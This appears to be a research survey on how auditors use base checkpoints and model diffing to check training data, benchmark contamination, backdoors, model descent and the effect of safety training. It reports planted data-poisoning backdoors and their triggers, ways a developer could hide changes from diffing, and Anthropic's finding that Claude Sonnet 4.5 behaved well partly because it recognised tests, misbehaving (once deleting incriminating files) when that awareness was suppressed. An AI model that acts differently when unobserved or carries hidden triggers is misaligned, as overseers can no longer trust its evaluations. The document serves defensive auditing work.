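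Some methods try to estimate contamination without the training data. In *DCR*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) ask a model questions about a benchmark, combine the results into a risk score between 0 and 1, and multiply the model's accuracy by one minus that score. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on SST-2, a 2013 test of whether a film review is positive or negative, the risk score was 0.5, which cut the accuracy from 92.9% to 46.4%. That is worse than guessing between two answers, so the adjustment must be too harsh here. Xu and colleagues say the adjusted figure isn't the model's true accuracy. A high risk score is a reason to look more closely, but nobody outside Alibaba can check it against Qwen's training data.

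### Poisoned training data

Developers collect most pretraining text from the web, so an attacker can try to influence a model by publishing text for it to train on. This is called data poisoning. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

Godey and colleagues planted two harmless backdoors in the training data of all their Gaperon models. Each trigger was a sequence of three Latin words. English text switched to French after one trigger and to German after the other. The training data contained 25,600 examples of each backdoor, a very small share of its trillions of tokens, and the models saw each example only once. On 1,000 new documents containing a trigger, the smallest model switched language about 90% of the time and the two larger ones at least 98%.

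This kind of backdoor can appear in a base checkpoint because the behaviour is a way of continuing text. An auditor who knows the trigger can compare the model's outputs for the same prompts with and without it. An auditor who knows which falsehoods were planted can test for those too, and the Gaperon data includes 130 entries about invented people and things. But planted behaviour may not appear in the base checkpoint if it depends on skills from post-training, such as using tools, and the checkpoint can't contain a backdoor added during fine-tuning.

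An unknown trigger is much harder to find. With 10,000 candidate words, there are a trillion possible three-word sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take more than 30 years. The auditor would also have to recognise the planted behaviour. A sudden switch to French is obvious, but slightly worse code or a slant in favour of one company is not. In a real attack, the trigger could be a common phrase or a topic, and it could be longer than three words.

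Access to the training data makes the search easier but doesn't guarantee success. For Gaperon, an auditor could look for English documents that change language partway through and check what comes just before the change. But the auditor would first have to suspect this kind of poisoning, and ordinary bilingual pages would produce many false alarms.

### What the data and earlier checkpoints add

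The table separates what an auditor can establish from the weights of a single base checkpoint from what takes more of the developer's records.

| Question | Weights of one checkpoint | With the training data and earlier checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on this passage? | Can show that it did, if the passage is long, distinctive and highly probable; can't show that it didn't | A search settles the matter for exact copies, less so for paraphrases |
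| Did it train on this collection? | Sometimes, given comparable texts that it hasn't seen | A search shows how much of the collection is there |
| Did contamination raise its score? | Grounds for suspicion | A search finds leaked questions; measuring their effect takes retraining |
| Which documents lie behind this output? | No | A search finds candidates |
| When did the model learn this? | No | Earlier checkpoints narrow it down |
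| Does it have a backdoor? | Can confirm a suspected trigger | May find suspicious documents |

To trace an output to its source, an auditor can use infini-gram, a tool that indexes huge bodies of text and searches them for strings of any length. Godey and colleagues used it to search for MMLU questions and found an educational website that had published many of the electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations. The website's text was in OLMo 2's training data, so if OLMo 2 reproduced one of those explanations, the website would be an obvious candidate for the source. But a match doesn't prove that the document caused the output, because the model might have produced the same text after training only on similar pages. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the model without the document and its near-copies, as they can with Olmicro.

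Earlier checkpoints help an auditor work out when a model learned something. The auditor can compute the probability of the same suffix at each checkpoint and find the two consecutive checkpoints between which it jumps. If the developer has also published the order of the training data, the auditor can then read what the model trained on between those two checkpoints.

The final checkpoint is a poor guide to this history because models forget. In one experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues, German–English test examples concentrated early in training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's BLEU score to about 70, but it had fallen to about 40 some 100,000 steps later. Examples spread evenly through training had the largest lasting effect, but caused no sharp jump that would show when the model saw them. A passage the model memorised and later forgot might be detectable only in earlier checkpoints.

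Trinity Large would be a good case for such a comparison, because Arcee's technical report says that Base trained on FLAN and the model card implies that it didn't. An auditor could take distinctive FLAN examples and compute their suffix probabilities in both Base and TrueBase. High probabilities in Base and low ones in TrueBase would support the technical report. High probabilities in TrueBase would cast doubt on Arcee's statement that this checkpoint had seen no instruction data, although copies of FLAN on ordinary web pages could also produce them. If the probabilities were low in both, the auditor would still need the training data to determine whether Base trained on FLAN.

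## How can auditors find what post-training changed?

Auditors can compare the two models of a matched pair directly, which researchers call model diffing. A program subtracts one model's outputs, weights or activations from the other's, and the auditor tries to interpret the difference. This can reveal changes that nobody expected. Ordinary tests find only the behaviours that someone thought to test for, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026).

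### Comparing outputs

The easiest approach compares only the text that the models write. An auditor sends the same prompts to both models, then has another language model read the replies and describe any consistent differences in plain English. Kempf and colleagues compared an improved version of this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a more elaborate tool explained below. The two performed about equally well, and the plain-English method usually found broader differences in behaviour. It doesn't need access to the weights, so an auditor could start with it. But it misses anything that doesn't occur in the replies, such as a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations or only after a trigger.

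*Diff Mining* (2026) runs the base and fine-tuned models over the same texts and compares their logits at each position. Logits are the scores a model gives every token in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. The method then combines the results into a ranked list of the tokens most characteristic of the fine-tuned model. If "invest" and "stocks" ranked highest, the auditor would suspect training on financial text.

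The list couldn't show whether the model's financial advice was careful or reckless. A list for a base model and its chat version would probably also contain many greetings and linking words, since Lin and colleagues found that the two versions of Llama 2 differed mostly in style.

### Comparing weights

Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying activations by matrices of weights. If a layer turns an activation vector a into W · a, then post-training changes the result by ΔW · a, where

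ΔW = W_post − W_base

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for new behaviour in ΔW itself, so they don't need the data that the developer used for fine-tuning. They break the matrix into simple parts with a standard technique, singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the input, v, and pushes the output in one direction, u. The singular value σ gives the strength of the push, and the strongest part comes first. Take a layer with only two inputs and two outputs:

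ΔW = [[1.2, 0], [1.6, 0]]

For an input (a₁, a₂), the output changes by (1.2a₁, 1.6a₁), which equals 2a₁ · (0.6, 0.8). The weight change has singular values 2 and 0, and the output direction for the first is (0.6, 0.8). So fine-tuning can only have moved this layer's output along that line, whatever the input.

Zhong and Raghunathan keep the output directions and measure how closely the model's activations line up with them, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An activation of (3, 4) has a similarity of (3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 1 with the direction in the example, and an activation of (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. The program records the highest and lowest similarity for each direction across thousands of ordinary conversations, then flags any text in which a token's similarity falls outside that range. If the range in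 the example ran from −0.4 to 0.5, the program would flag (3, 4).

The researchers took the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer. Some ordinary texts will cause a false alarm by setting a record high or low on one of these directions. For a given direction, a new ordinary text has a 1/n chance of setting a record high and the same chance of setting a record low, where n counts the new text and all the earlier ones. The false-alarm rate for t directions is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% with 1,000 directions and 50,000 texts. The measured rates were mostly below 1%.

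The researchers tested the method on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. They also tested it on models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget a topic. The table gives the share of relevant conversations that the program flagged by the end of the model's reply.

| Fine-tuned models | Reference model | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
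|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors from low-rank fine-tuning, five kinds of trigger | Llama 2 7B chat | 100% for four, 67% for one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoors from full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | Llama 2 7B chat | 100%, 100% and 93% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback, five models | Llama 2 7B base | 99.8% on average | 0.7% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | Llama 2 7B chat | 91.0% | 1.8% |
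| Unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Zephyr 7B | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned harmful content ("Circuit Breaker") | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 95.4% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan say that the method flags 93% to 100% of backdoor uses across nine setups, but their results include one setup at 66.67%. They attribute this to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so widened the normal range. But when they repeated the experiment with invented words, the figure rose only to 69.70%. The accuracy of "up to 95.42%" on unlearned topics in their abstract comes from the Circuit Breaker model alone. For the biology and cybersecurity model, the method missed nearly two-thirds of the relevant conversations.

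The directions help cause the new behaviour. When the researchers removed the flagged components from the activations of the biology and cybersecurity model, its score on a test of hazardous biology rose from 31.2 to 56.2, compared with 63.7 before unlearning. So the model had kept much of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove.

### Auditing three released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method without looking for a particular behaviour. They applied it to the instruct versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with each model's base as the reference. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words, and they searched the summaries for keywords.

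The word "refusal" appeared in about 5.5% of the summaries for Llama and Qwen, but only 1.6% for OLMo. Emoji came up in 26 of Qwen's summaries, two of Llama's, and one of OLMo's. Only Qwen had summaries about politics, some of them about Chinese political essays. The researchers hadn't expected all three models to have at least one summary about prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

Some of these findings held up when the researchers tested the models' behaviour. On 50 requests where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But Llama had more emoji summaries than OLMo even though it used emoji less often, so the number of summaries is a poor measure of how strong a habit is.

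OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could also compare the summaries with it. About 0.1% of the examples concerned Midjourney, and three summaries mentioned it. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the data but appeared in no summary. The researchers suggest that training on a topic doesn't always change a model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the summaries also lose information. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme one, were about Chinese political theory, but the summary mentioned only that the texts broke off mid-sentence.

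This kind of audit can reveal only behaviours that occur in the million conversations. If none of the conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the auditor won't find the backdoor before release. The monitoring program could still flag the trigger when someone first used it, so the method is more useful for watching a deployed model than for clearing one before release.

A hostile developer could also defeat the subtraction by reordering the model's internal dimensions. The model would behave as before, but its weights would no longer line up with the base model's. Zhong and Raghunathan note that an auditor could notice this because the difference between the two sets of weights would be suspiciously large.

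### Comparing activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues compared what the two models compute on the same text. They took 10,000 random web texts, ran the beginning of each through both models, and subtracted the base model's activations in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference over all the texts:

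δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_base)

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so the average shows what the fine-tuned model adds to its activations regardless of the input. To interpret it, the researchers converted the average into the tokens it most resembles. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "invest". When the researchers added the multiple and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model promoted high-growth stocks.

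The tests covered 33 "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a known peculiarity. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a game in which they had to hide a word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

An auditing agent based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had learned. It received the tokens and the altered replies, and could send five prompts to both models. Another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 or more meant that it had identified the general subject. The agent scored at least 2 for 91% of the organisms. A second agent, which could only chat with the models, did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents did worse on the details, with the first scoring 4 or more for 30%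 of the organisms and the second for 1%.

*Narrow Finetuning* warns against expecting such results for real post-training. Every document in an organism's training data is about the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by keeping that subject active all the time. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the component of each fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the base model's values. The fine-tuned models then predicted their own training data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary web text better, which suggests that the trace comes from overfitting.

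Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents could no longer identify the subject on average. Ordinary chat training, which covers thousands of subjects, left little or no trace. The 91% therefore applies to an unusually easy case. A developer could hide a narrow objective by adding unrelated text, though some models then learned the objective less well.

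### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that describes a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. A crosscoder applies the same idea to two models at once. For a given text, feature j has one strength, f_j, which both models share, but a separate direction in each model:

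h_base ≈ b_base + Σ f_j · d_j,base

h_chat ≈ b_chat + Σ f_j · d_j,chat

Here h stands for the activations and b for a constant. In the original version, training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

‖error in h_base‖² + ‖error in h_chat‖² + λ · Σ f_j · (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. The last term, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. If only the chat model uses a feature, the base model's direction for it should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore sort the features by comparing the two lengths:

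Δ_norm = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A feature counts as chat-only if its Δ_norm is between 0.9 and 1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is below 0.1. For example, if a feature's direction has a length of 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, Δ_norm is 0.975 and the feature counts as chat-only. If the length in the base model were 1.8 instead, Δ_norm would be 0.55 and the feature would count as shared.

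Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many "chat-only" features also exist in the base model. They identified two causes, both of which come from the penalty:

- In complete shrinkage, the base model has a weak version of the concept. Representing it would cost more in the penalty than it would save in error, so training sets the base model's direction to zero.
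- In latent decoupling, the dictionary represents the same concept in the base model with other features. The researchers found pairs, one labelled chat-only and the other base-only, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect such cases, they measured how much of the chat model's direction for a feature was needed to explain each model's activations, then divided the base model's amount by the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 for a feature specific to chat and near 1 for one equally present in both models. They applied this test to a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and most of its 3,176 "chat-only" features did not qualify as specific to chat.

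A BatchTopK crosscoder, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, produced almost none of the false labels. Its chat-specific features included ones for false information, personal questions to the model, and several kinds of refusal with different triggers. This is the most direct evidence here about ordinary post-training, although it comes from one layer of one small model.

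Crosscoders have the opposite problem with narrow fine-tuning and tend to miss real changes. A feature that matters in only a few texts does little to reduce the total error, so the dictionary fills up with common features that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that are not shared, and adds a loss term for how well these features alone predict the difference between the two models' activations. It also has both models answer the same prompts and then runs each answer through both models, which brings out the differences.

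In tests on 10 model organisms, this version found features that changed the relevant behaviour when the researchers strengthened or weakened them. It did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders, but only about as well as the simple averaging in *Narrow Finetuning*. By default, Kassem and colleagues included the organism's fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training data. An outside auditor would seldom have it, but the researchers report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

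### How Anthropic used diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how the company used diffing to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters to auditors because a model might behave well only when it suspects a test. One method exaggerates the difference between two models' logits:

amplified = new + α · (new − old)

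Auditors can take the difference between the new and old models' logits, multiply it by a number α, and add the result to the new model's logits. Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and α = −1 gives the old one. If the new model gives a token a logit of 3 and the old model gives it 2, α = 1 raises the logit to 4. This makes rare changes in behaviour common enough to notice.

Anthropic applied this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, on scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave in its own interest. The amplified model was more likely than Sonnet 4.5 to say the situation looked like a test, and often said so earlier in its reply. On other prompts, it became blunt. For instance, it sometimes began with a "reality check" when a user got a fact wrong. Anthropic thinks this bluntness probably reflects its efforts to reduce sycophancy.

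The company also looked inside the model and found four features that became more active on tests of misaligned behaviour as training went on. It labelled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". To find out whether these features affected behaviour, researchers suppressed them and ten other directions, one at a time, on 100 of the scenarios.

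Without intervention, Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of the scenarios that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention testing less. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, at rates of up to 8% or 9%. In one scenario it deleted incriminating files that it had previously refused to touch. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength led to no misbehaviour, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the result.

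Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. Even with the most effective direction suppressed, it misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 did without any intervention (about 11%). Suppression had a slight effect on a test of research sabotage, and the model did not misbehave at all on one about financial crimes.

In this audit, diffing pointed to features worth studying, and the suppression experiments showed that some of them affected behaviour. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work, because it requires the weights of Sonnet 4.5 and snapshots from its training.

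### What a difference can't show

A difference between two models shows that training changed something, but not whether the change is harmful. Sonnet 4.5's bluntness could be a welcome drop in flattery or the beginning of rudeness, and auditors would need to test it with users to find out. A new refusal feature might protect people from dangerous instructions or stop a nurse from getting an answer about drug doses.

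Full post-training also changes many things at once, so the change an auditor cares about may be hard to separate from the rest. Zhong and Raghunathan tried flagging prompts by how far apart the two models' activations were. They tested this on five models with backdoors from poisoned human feedback, limiting false alarms on ordinary chats to 2%. The method caught 97% of triggered prompts in one model but only 12% in another. It also flagged many harmful prompts without a trigger, because the same training had taught the models to refuse them. Looking at many directions separately worked much better on these models, but someone still has to interpret hundreds of directions.

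Behaviour already in the base checkpoint cancels out in the subtraction. Suppose a developer had made a chat model from one of the Gaperon base models, which switch to French after a certain trigger. If that behaviour survived unchanged, both models would switch to French and the difference would be zero. The same applies to behaviour planted in mid-training and to refusal directions that base and chat models share. If post-training strengthens such a behaviour, the increase may show up, but the auditor could then mistake the behaviour for a new one. An auditor who finds no problems in the diff can conclude at most that post-training introduced none, not that the base model had none.

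### Choosing a reference model

The best reference model is usually the last checkpoint before the training the auditor wants to examine. For post-training as a whole, this is the final base checkpoint. If a company has fine-tuned someone else's chat model, that chat model is a better reference, because a comparison with the base would also show the original developer's changes. Zhong and Raghunathan followed this rule, so most of the reference models in their backdoor and unlearning tests had already been post-trained.

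The comparison can still work when the reference is an earlier checkpoint than the one that was finetuned. *Narrow Finetuning* repeated part of its experiment using the base model as the reference instead of the chat model from which the organisms were made. The traces were weaker, but the agent's grades were about the same. The monitoring program also caught almost every trigger in the five models with poisoned human feedback, where the reference was Llama 2's base model. Both cases involved a narrow, strongly trained behaviour, and auditors might miss a subtler one among the other changes.

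Detection is less reliable without a reference model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, they still detected every use of the backdoor in two of the five models. In another, they detected 7% of uses, which was below the false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

If no earlier version is public, an auditor can compare the model with one from another developer. The two models' weights don't correspond, so subtracting one set from the other is meaningless, but a crosscoder can learn a shared dictionary of features. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for claims of American superiority.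 In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

In tests on artificial data with known differences, the researchers' version found more of them than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits because missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one.

OpenAI never released a base checkpoint for gpt-oss, so comparing it with a different model is one of the few options outsiders have. The comparison can show that gpt-oss has a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text that the other model lacks, but not whether the mechanism came from pretraining or post-training, because the two models differ in both.

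## Can a base checkpoint help to verify that safety training worked?

A base checkpoint can help an auditor check where an assistant came from, whether post-training made it safer, and whether other people can get the same result. It is much less useful for checking whether the safer behaviour holds in every setting, and it can't prove that no hidden behaviour remains. A developer who claims to have "verified" its safety training could mean any of these five things, and each needs different evidence.

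| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the base checkpoint adds |
|---|---|---|
| The released model descends from this base | Similar weights, or a record or proof of the training | One of the two models to compare |
| Post-training caused the safer behaviour | The same tests before and after, preferably at every stage | The "before" score |
| Others can reproduce the result | The post-training data, code and settings, and repeat runs | The same starting point |
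| The behaviour holds across contexts | Tests in many settings, including ones that resemble the training data | Little: a hint whether a strange prompt causes trouble by itself |
| No hidden behaviour remains | A check of every possible input, which nobody can do | A reference for model diffing, but no proof |

### Descent: comparing weights

Developers' labels are weak evidence of which model another was built from. Hugging Face lets developers name a model's parent but doesn't verify the entry, and more than 60% of the models on the site document no parent, according to a count cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

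The weights are better evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to test whether two models started from the same random initial weights. Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. Two models trained from different initial weights would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas fine-tuning leaves the units where they were.

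In the simplest version of the test, a program shuffles one model's units many times and counts how often a shuffled copy resembles the other model at least as closely as the original does:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar) / (1 + number of shuffled copies)

With 99 copies, a fine-tuned model and its base should score 1/100, or 0.01. For unrelated models, every value from 0.01 to 1 is equally likely. A faster version pairs the most similar units and checks whether they come in the same order in both models.

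Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B design and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on 750 billion more tokens, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Comparing the models' predictions didn't work, because CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than Amber's did, although Amber was trained independently.

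These tests are practical. The tool from Bin Adil and Aamir reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a 7-billion-parameter model and takes about two minutes on a laptop. It picked the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates and made no false matches, though the benchmark had only 15 models. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) scored descendants of small GPT-2 models on a scale where 1 means related. Fine-tuned models averaged 0.98, and models with 30% to 70% of their weights removed averaged 0.94. Distilled models, which are trained only on another model's outputs, scored 0.002, about the same as unrelated models.

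If a company keeps its assistant's weights private, an auditor can compare outputs instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a suspect model's outputs match its supposed parent's more often than they match those of unrelated control models. This is less direct than comparing weights, and heavy fine-tuning can make matches less frequent.

A match in the weights shows only that two models share an origin, so two assistants made from the same base also match. An auditor who compared Trinity-Large-Preview with TrueBase would presumably find a match too, even though Arcee made Preview from the later checkpoint. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a model can match two versions of Mistral-7B so closely that the tool reports a tie. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to distinguish models with a shared base from models that merely belong to the same series.

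The match also doesn't show which model came first. A dishonest developer could retrain a finished assistant to continue documents and publish the result as its "base". Since Llemma still matched Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training, a match rules out almost nothing a developer might have done in between.

### Descent: proofs of training

A developer would need to provide evidence about the training itself to show what happened between the two checkpoints. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that developers record the order of the training data and save intermediate weights. A verifier could then repeat the training and check that it leads to the final model.

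A developer's record of its training can be false. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) points out that a developer could claim that training began with the final weights, which would leave no training to repeat. A base checkpoint published before post-training would prevent this, because the record would have to start from those weights. Other forgeries might still be possible, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites later work that found ways to fake a proof of learning with little computation.

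*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that repeating a training run also takes as much computation as the original, and that developers would probably refuse to hand over their data and weights. Starting from the base checkpoint would reduce the computation. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a verifier would have to repeat about 9 days of post-training instead of all 56 days of training.

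A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer keep the data and weights secret. It is a short piece of cryptographic evidence that a computation followed stated rules, and anyone can check it within seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that produce these proofs for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the base weights fixed. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single training step took two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to Olmo 3's post-training, a proof would take about 25 years on the original hardware.

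Akgül, Borg and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). They describe a system for proving that a released model came from a public starting checkpoint under a declared training programme, which is almost exactly what an auditor would want to check, and they say this is feasible today. Xia and colleagues list the system as taking 17 to 31 seconds per step but couldn't find the size of the model, so it is hard to tell how the method would scale. It also covers only fine-tuning that changes a small share of the weights, while developers often change all of them.

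Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider a proof of full training too computationally demanding for large language models. In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer instead proves what score the finished checkpoint gets on texts the auditor chooses, while keeping the model secret. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model. This avoids proving each training step, but it doesn't show which base model the checkpoint came from.

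Xia and colleagues mention a faster option, trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can produce evidence of what ran inside them. The auditor still has to trust the chip's maker. For now, an auditor can easily confirm that two models are related, but will usually have to rely on the developer's account of the training in between. Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer followed the declared procedure, not that the procedure made the model safe.

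### Testing before and after

Auditors need test results from before and after post-training to find out whether it made a model safer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish both. The earlier results estimate how much harm someone could do after getting around the safeguards, and the later results show how well the safeguards work on ordinary users.

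The two results can lead to different decisions. If a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, a company might offer it through a monitored service but shouldn't release its weights. If a model has no dangerous abilities and rarely refuses, it may be safe to release now, but the company needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable one.

Bowen and colleagues looked at what companies had published by early 2025. Only OpenAI had reported detailed results for both.

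| Company and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, with few details |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear which version it tested | Unclear which version it tested |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | Brief results only |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Safety Institute, mostly tested models with their safeguards on, perhaps because companies gave them no other version. Bowen and colleagues compared four models on dangerous chemistry, also without versions from before safety training, so they estimated each model's knowledge from multiple-choice questions that it would seldom refuse. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75%. But when the researchers asked 39 open questions that sounded more like real requests for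 help with weapons, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with 10% to 15%. Together, the two tests showed that the models had similar knowledge but very different safeguards.

One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model can't help anyone build a weapon, it doesn't matter whether it refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still matters for the next model, which may be able to help. They also accept that their proposal is about misuse and would do less to reveal a model that deceives its testers.

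The survey is too old to describe current practice, since the companies have replaced all of these models. There are some signs that practice is changing. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI would have had developers compare a model's risks with and without safeguards, although Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop this. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went beyond a before-and-after test by using snapshots from different points in training.

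### Why two measurements may not be enough

Suppose a developer gives the same 500 harmful prompts to a model at three stages. The base model gives unsafe answers to 40% of them, the model after supervised fine-tuning to 12%, and the final model after reinforcement learning to 15%. A report that compared only the first and last stages would show a fall of 25 percentage points. It would leave out the rise from 12% to 15%, and so the possibility that reinforcement learning may have made the model slightly less safe.

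The rise from 12% to 15% could also be chance. For two separate samples of n prompts, the 95% interval for a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ is approximately

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The measured change is a rise of 3 points, plus or minus about 4, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. The developer would need about 1,000 prompts per stage to reduce the margin to 3 points.

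Because the prompts are the same at each stage, the developer can also compare the answers prompt by prompt. The model gave 60 unsafe answers before reinforcement learning and 75 after it. If 55 prompts led to unsafe answers both times, then 5 answers went from unsafe to safe and 20 went from safe to unsafe. The margin of error for this paired comparison is only about 2 points, so the rise would probably be real. If only 20 prompts had led to unsafe answers both times, 40 answers would have become safe and 55 unsafe, and the margin would be back to about 4 points. Developers should publish the results for each prompt as well as the totals.

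The base model's 40% needs the most care, because off-topic replies can make a base model look safer than it is.

### Base or helpful-only?

Bowen and colleagues define a "pre-mitigation" model as one that doesn't refuse any request and is at least as capable as the released model. A base checkpoint usually meets neither condition. Some base models refuse a fair number of harmful requests, and they are bad at following test instructions. A helpful-only model comes closer to the definition.

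But developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so no checkpoint has learned only to be helpful. The developer then has to train a separate helpful-only model for the test, and the test's result depends on how well this was done. Anthropic didn't say how often its "low-refusal" models refused, and the models that Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Keeping a helpful-only model on a company's servers is also dangerous, because a thief would get a capable assistant with no safeguards.

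The base checkpoint already exists, and no post-training decision has affected it. It is the better "before" model for measuring the effect of post-training as a whole. A helpful-only model is better for measuring dangerous abilities and for isolating the effect of safety training, as long as the rest of its training matches the released model's.

Suppose the developer in the example also trained a helpful-only version, and it gave unsafe answers to 85% of the prompts. The fall from 40% to 15% would then greatly understate the effect of the safety training. Learning to follow instructions would have raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40% to 85%, and safety training would have lowered it from 85% to 15%. An auditor with only the base and final models couldn't see either effect.

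### Reproducing the result

If the base checkpoint is public, other researchers can repeat the safety training, provided the developer also publishes the data and settings. Most developers don't. *Refuse without Refusal* gives this lack of disclosure as its reason for starting from base models. It also tested the companies' own instruct versions, but couldn't explain the differences between them because the companies hadn't disclosed how they trained them.

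They instead fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples, all from public datasets, and published their code. In one version of the safety data, each response began with a stock refusal and then explained the danger. In another, each response gave only the explanation. Both versions of the Llama model complied with just 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. But on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, the model trained with stock refusals complied with 39% and the one trained only on explanations complied with 71%. Both started from the same weights and trained on the same requests, so the stock refusals must account for most of the difference.

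The Mistral results show how much a model's compliance with harmful requests depends on post-training. None of the researchers' versions complied with more than 8% of requests on either of their two main sets of harmful requests, compared with about 70% for the official instruct model. An auditor couldn't have predicted from the base checkpoint whether the finished assistant would comply with most of these requests.

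An auditor can establish cause more firmly than with a before-and-after test by training two copies of the same base checkpoint, one with the safety examples and one without. If everything else is kept the same, any consistent difference in safety would come from those examples. This takes more computation than testing two finished models, but far less than pretraining.

### Behaviour in other contexts

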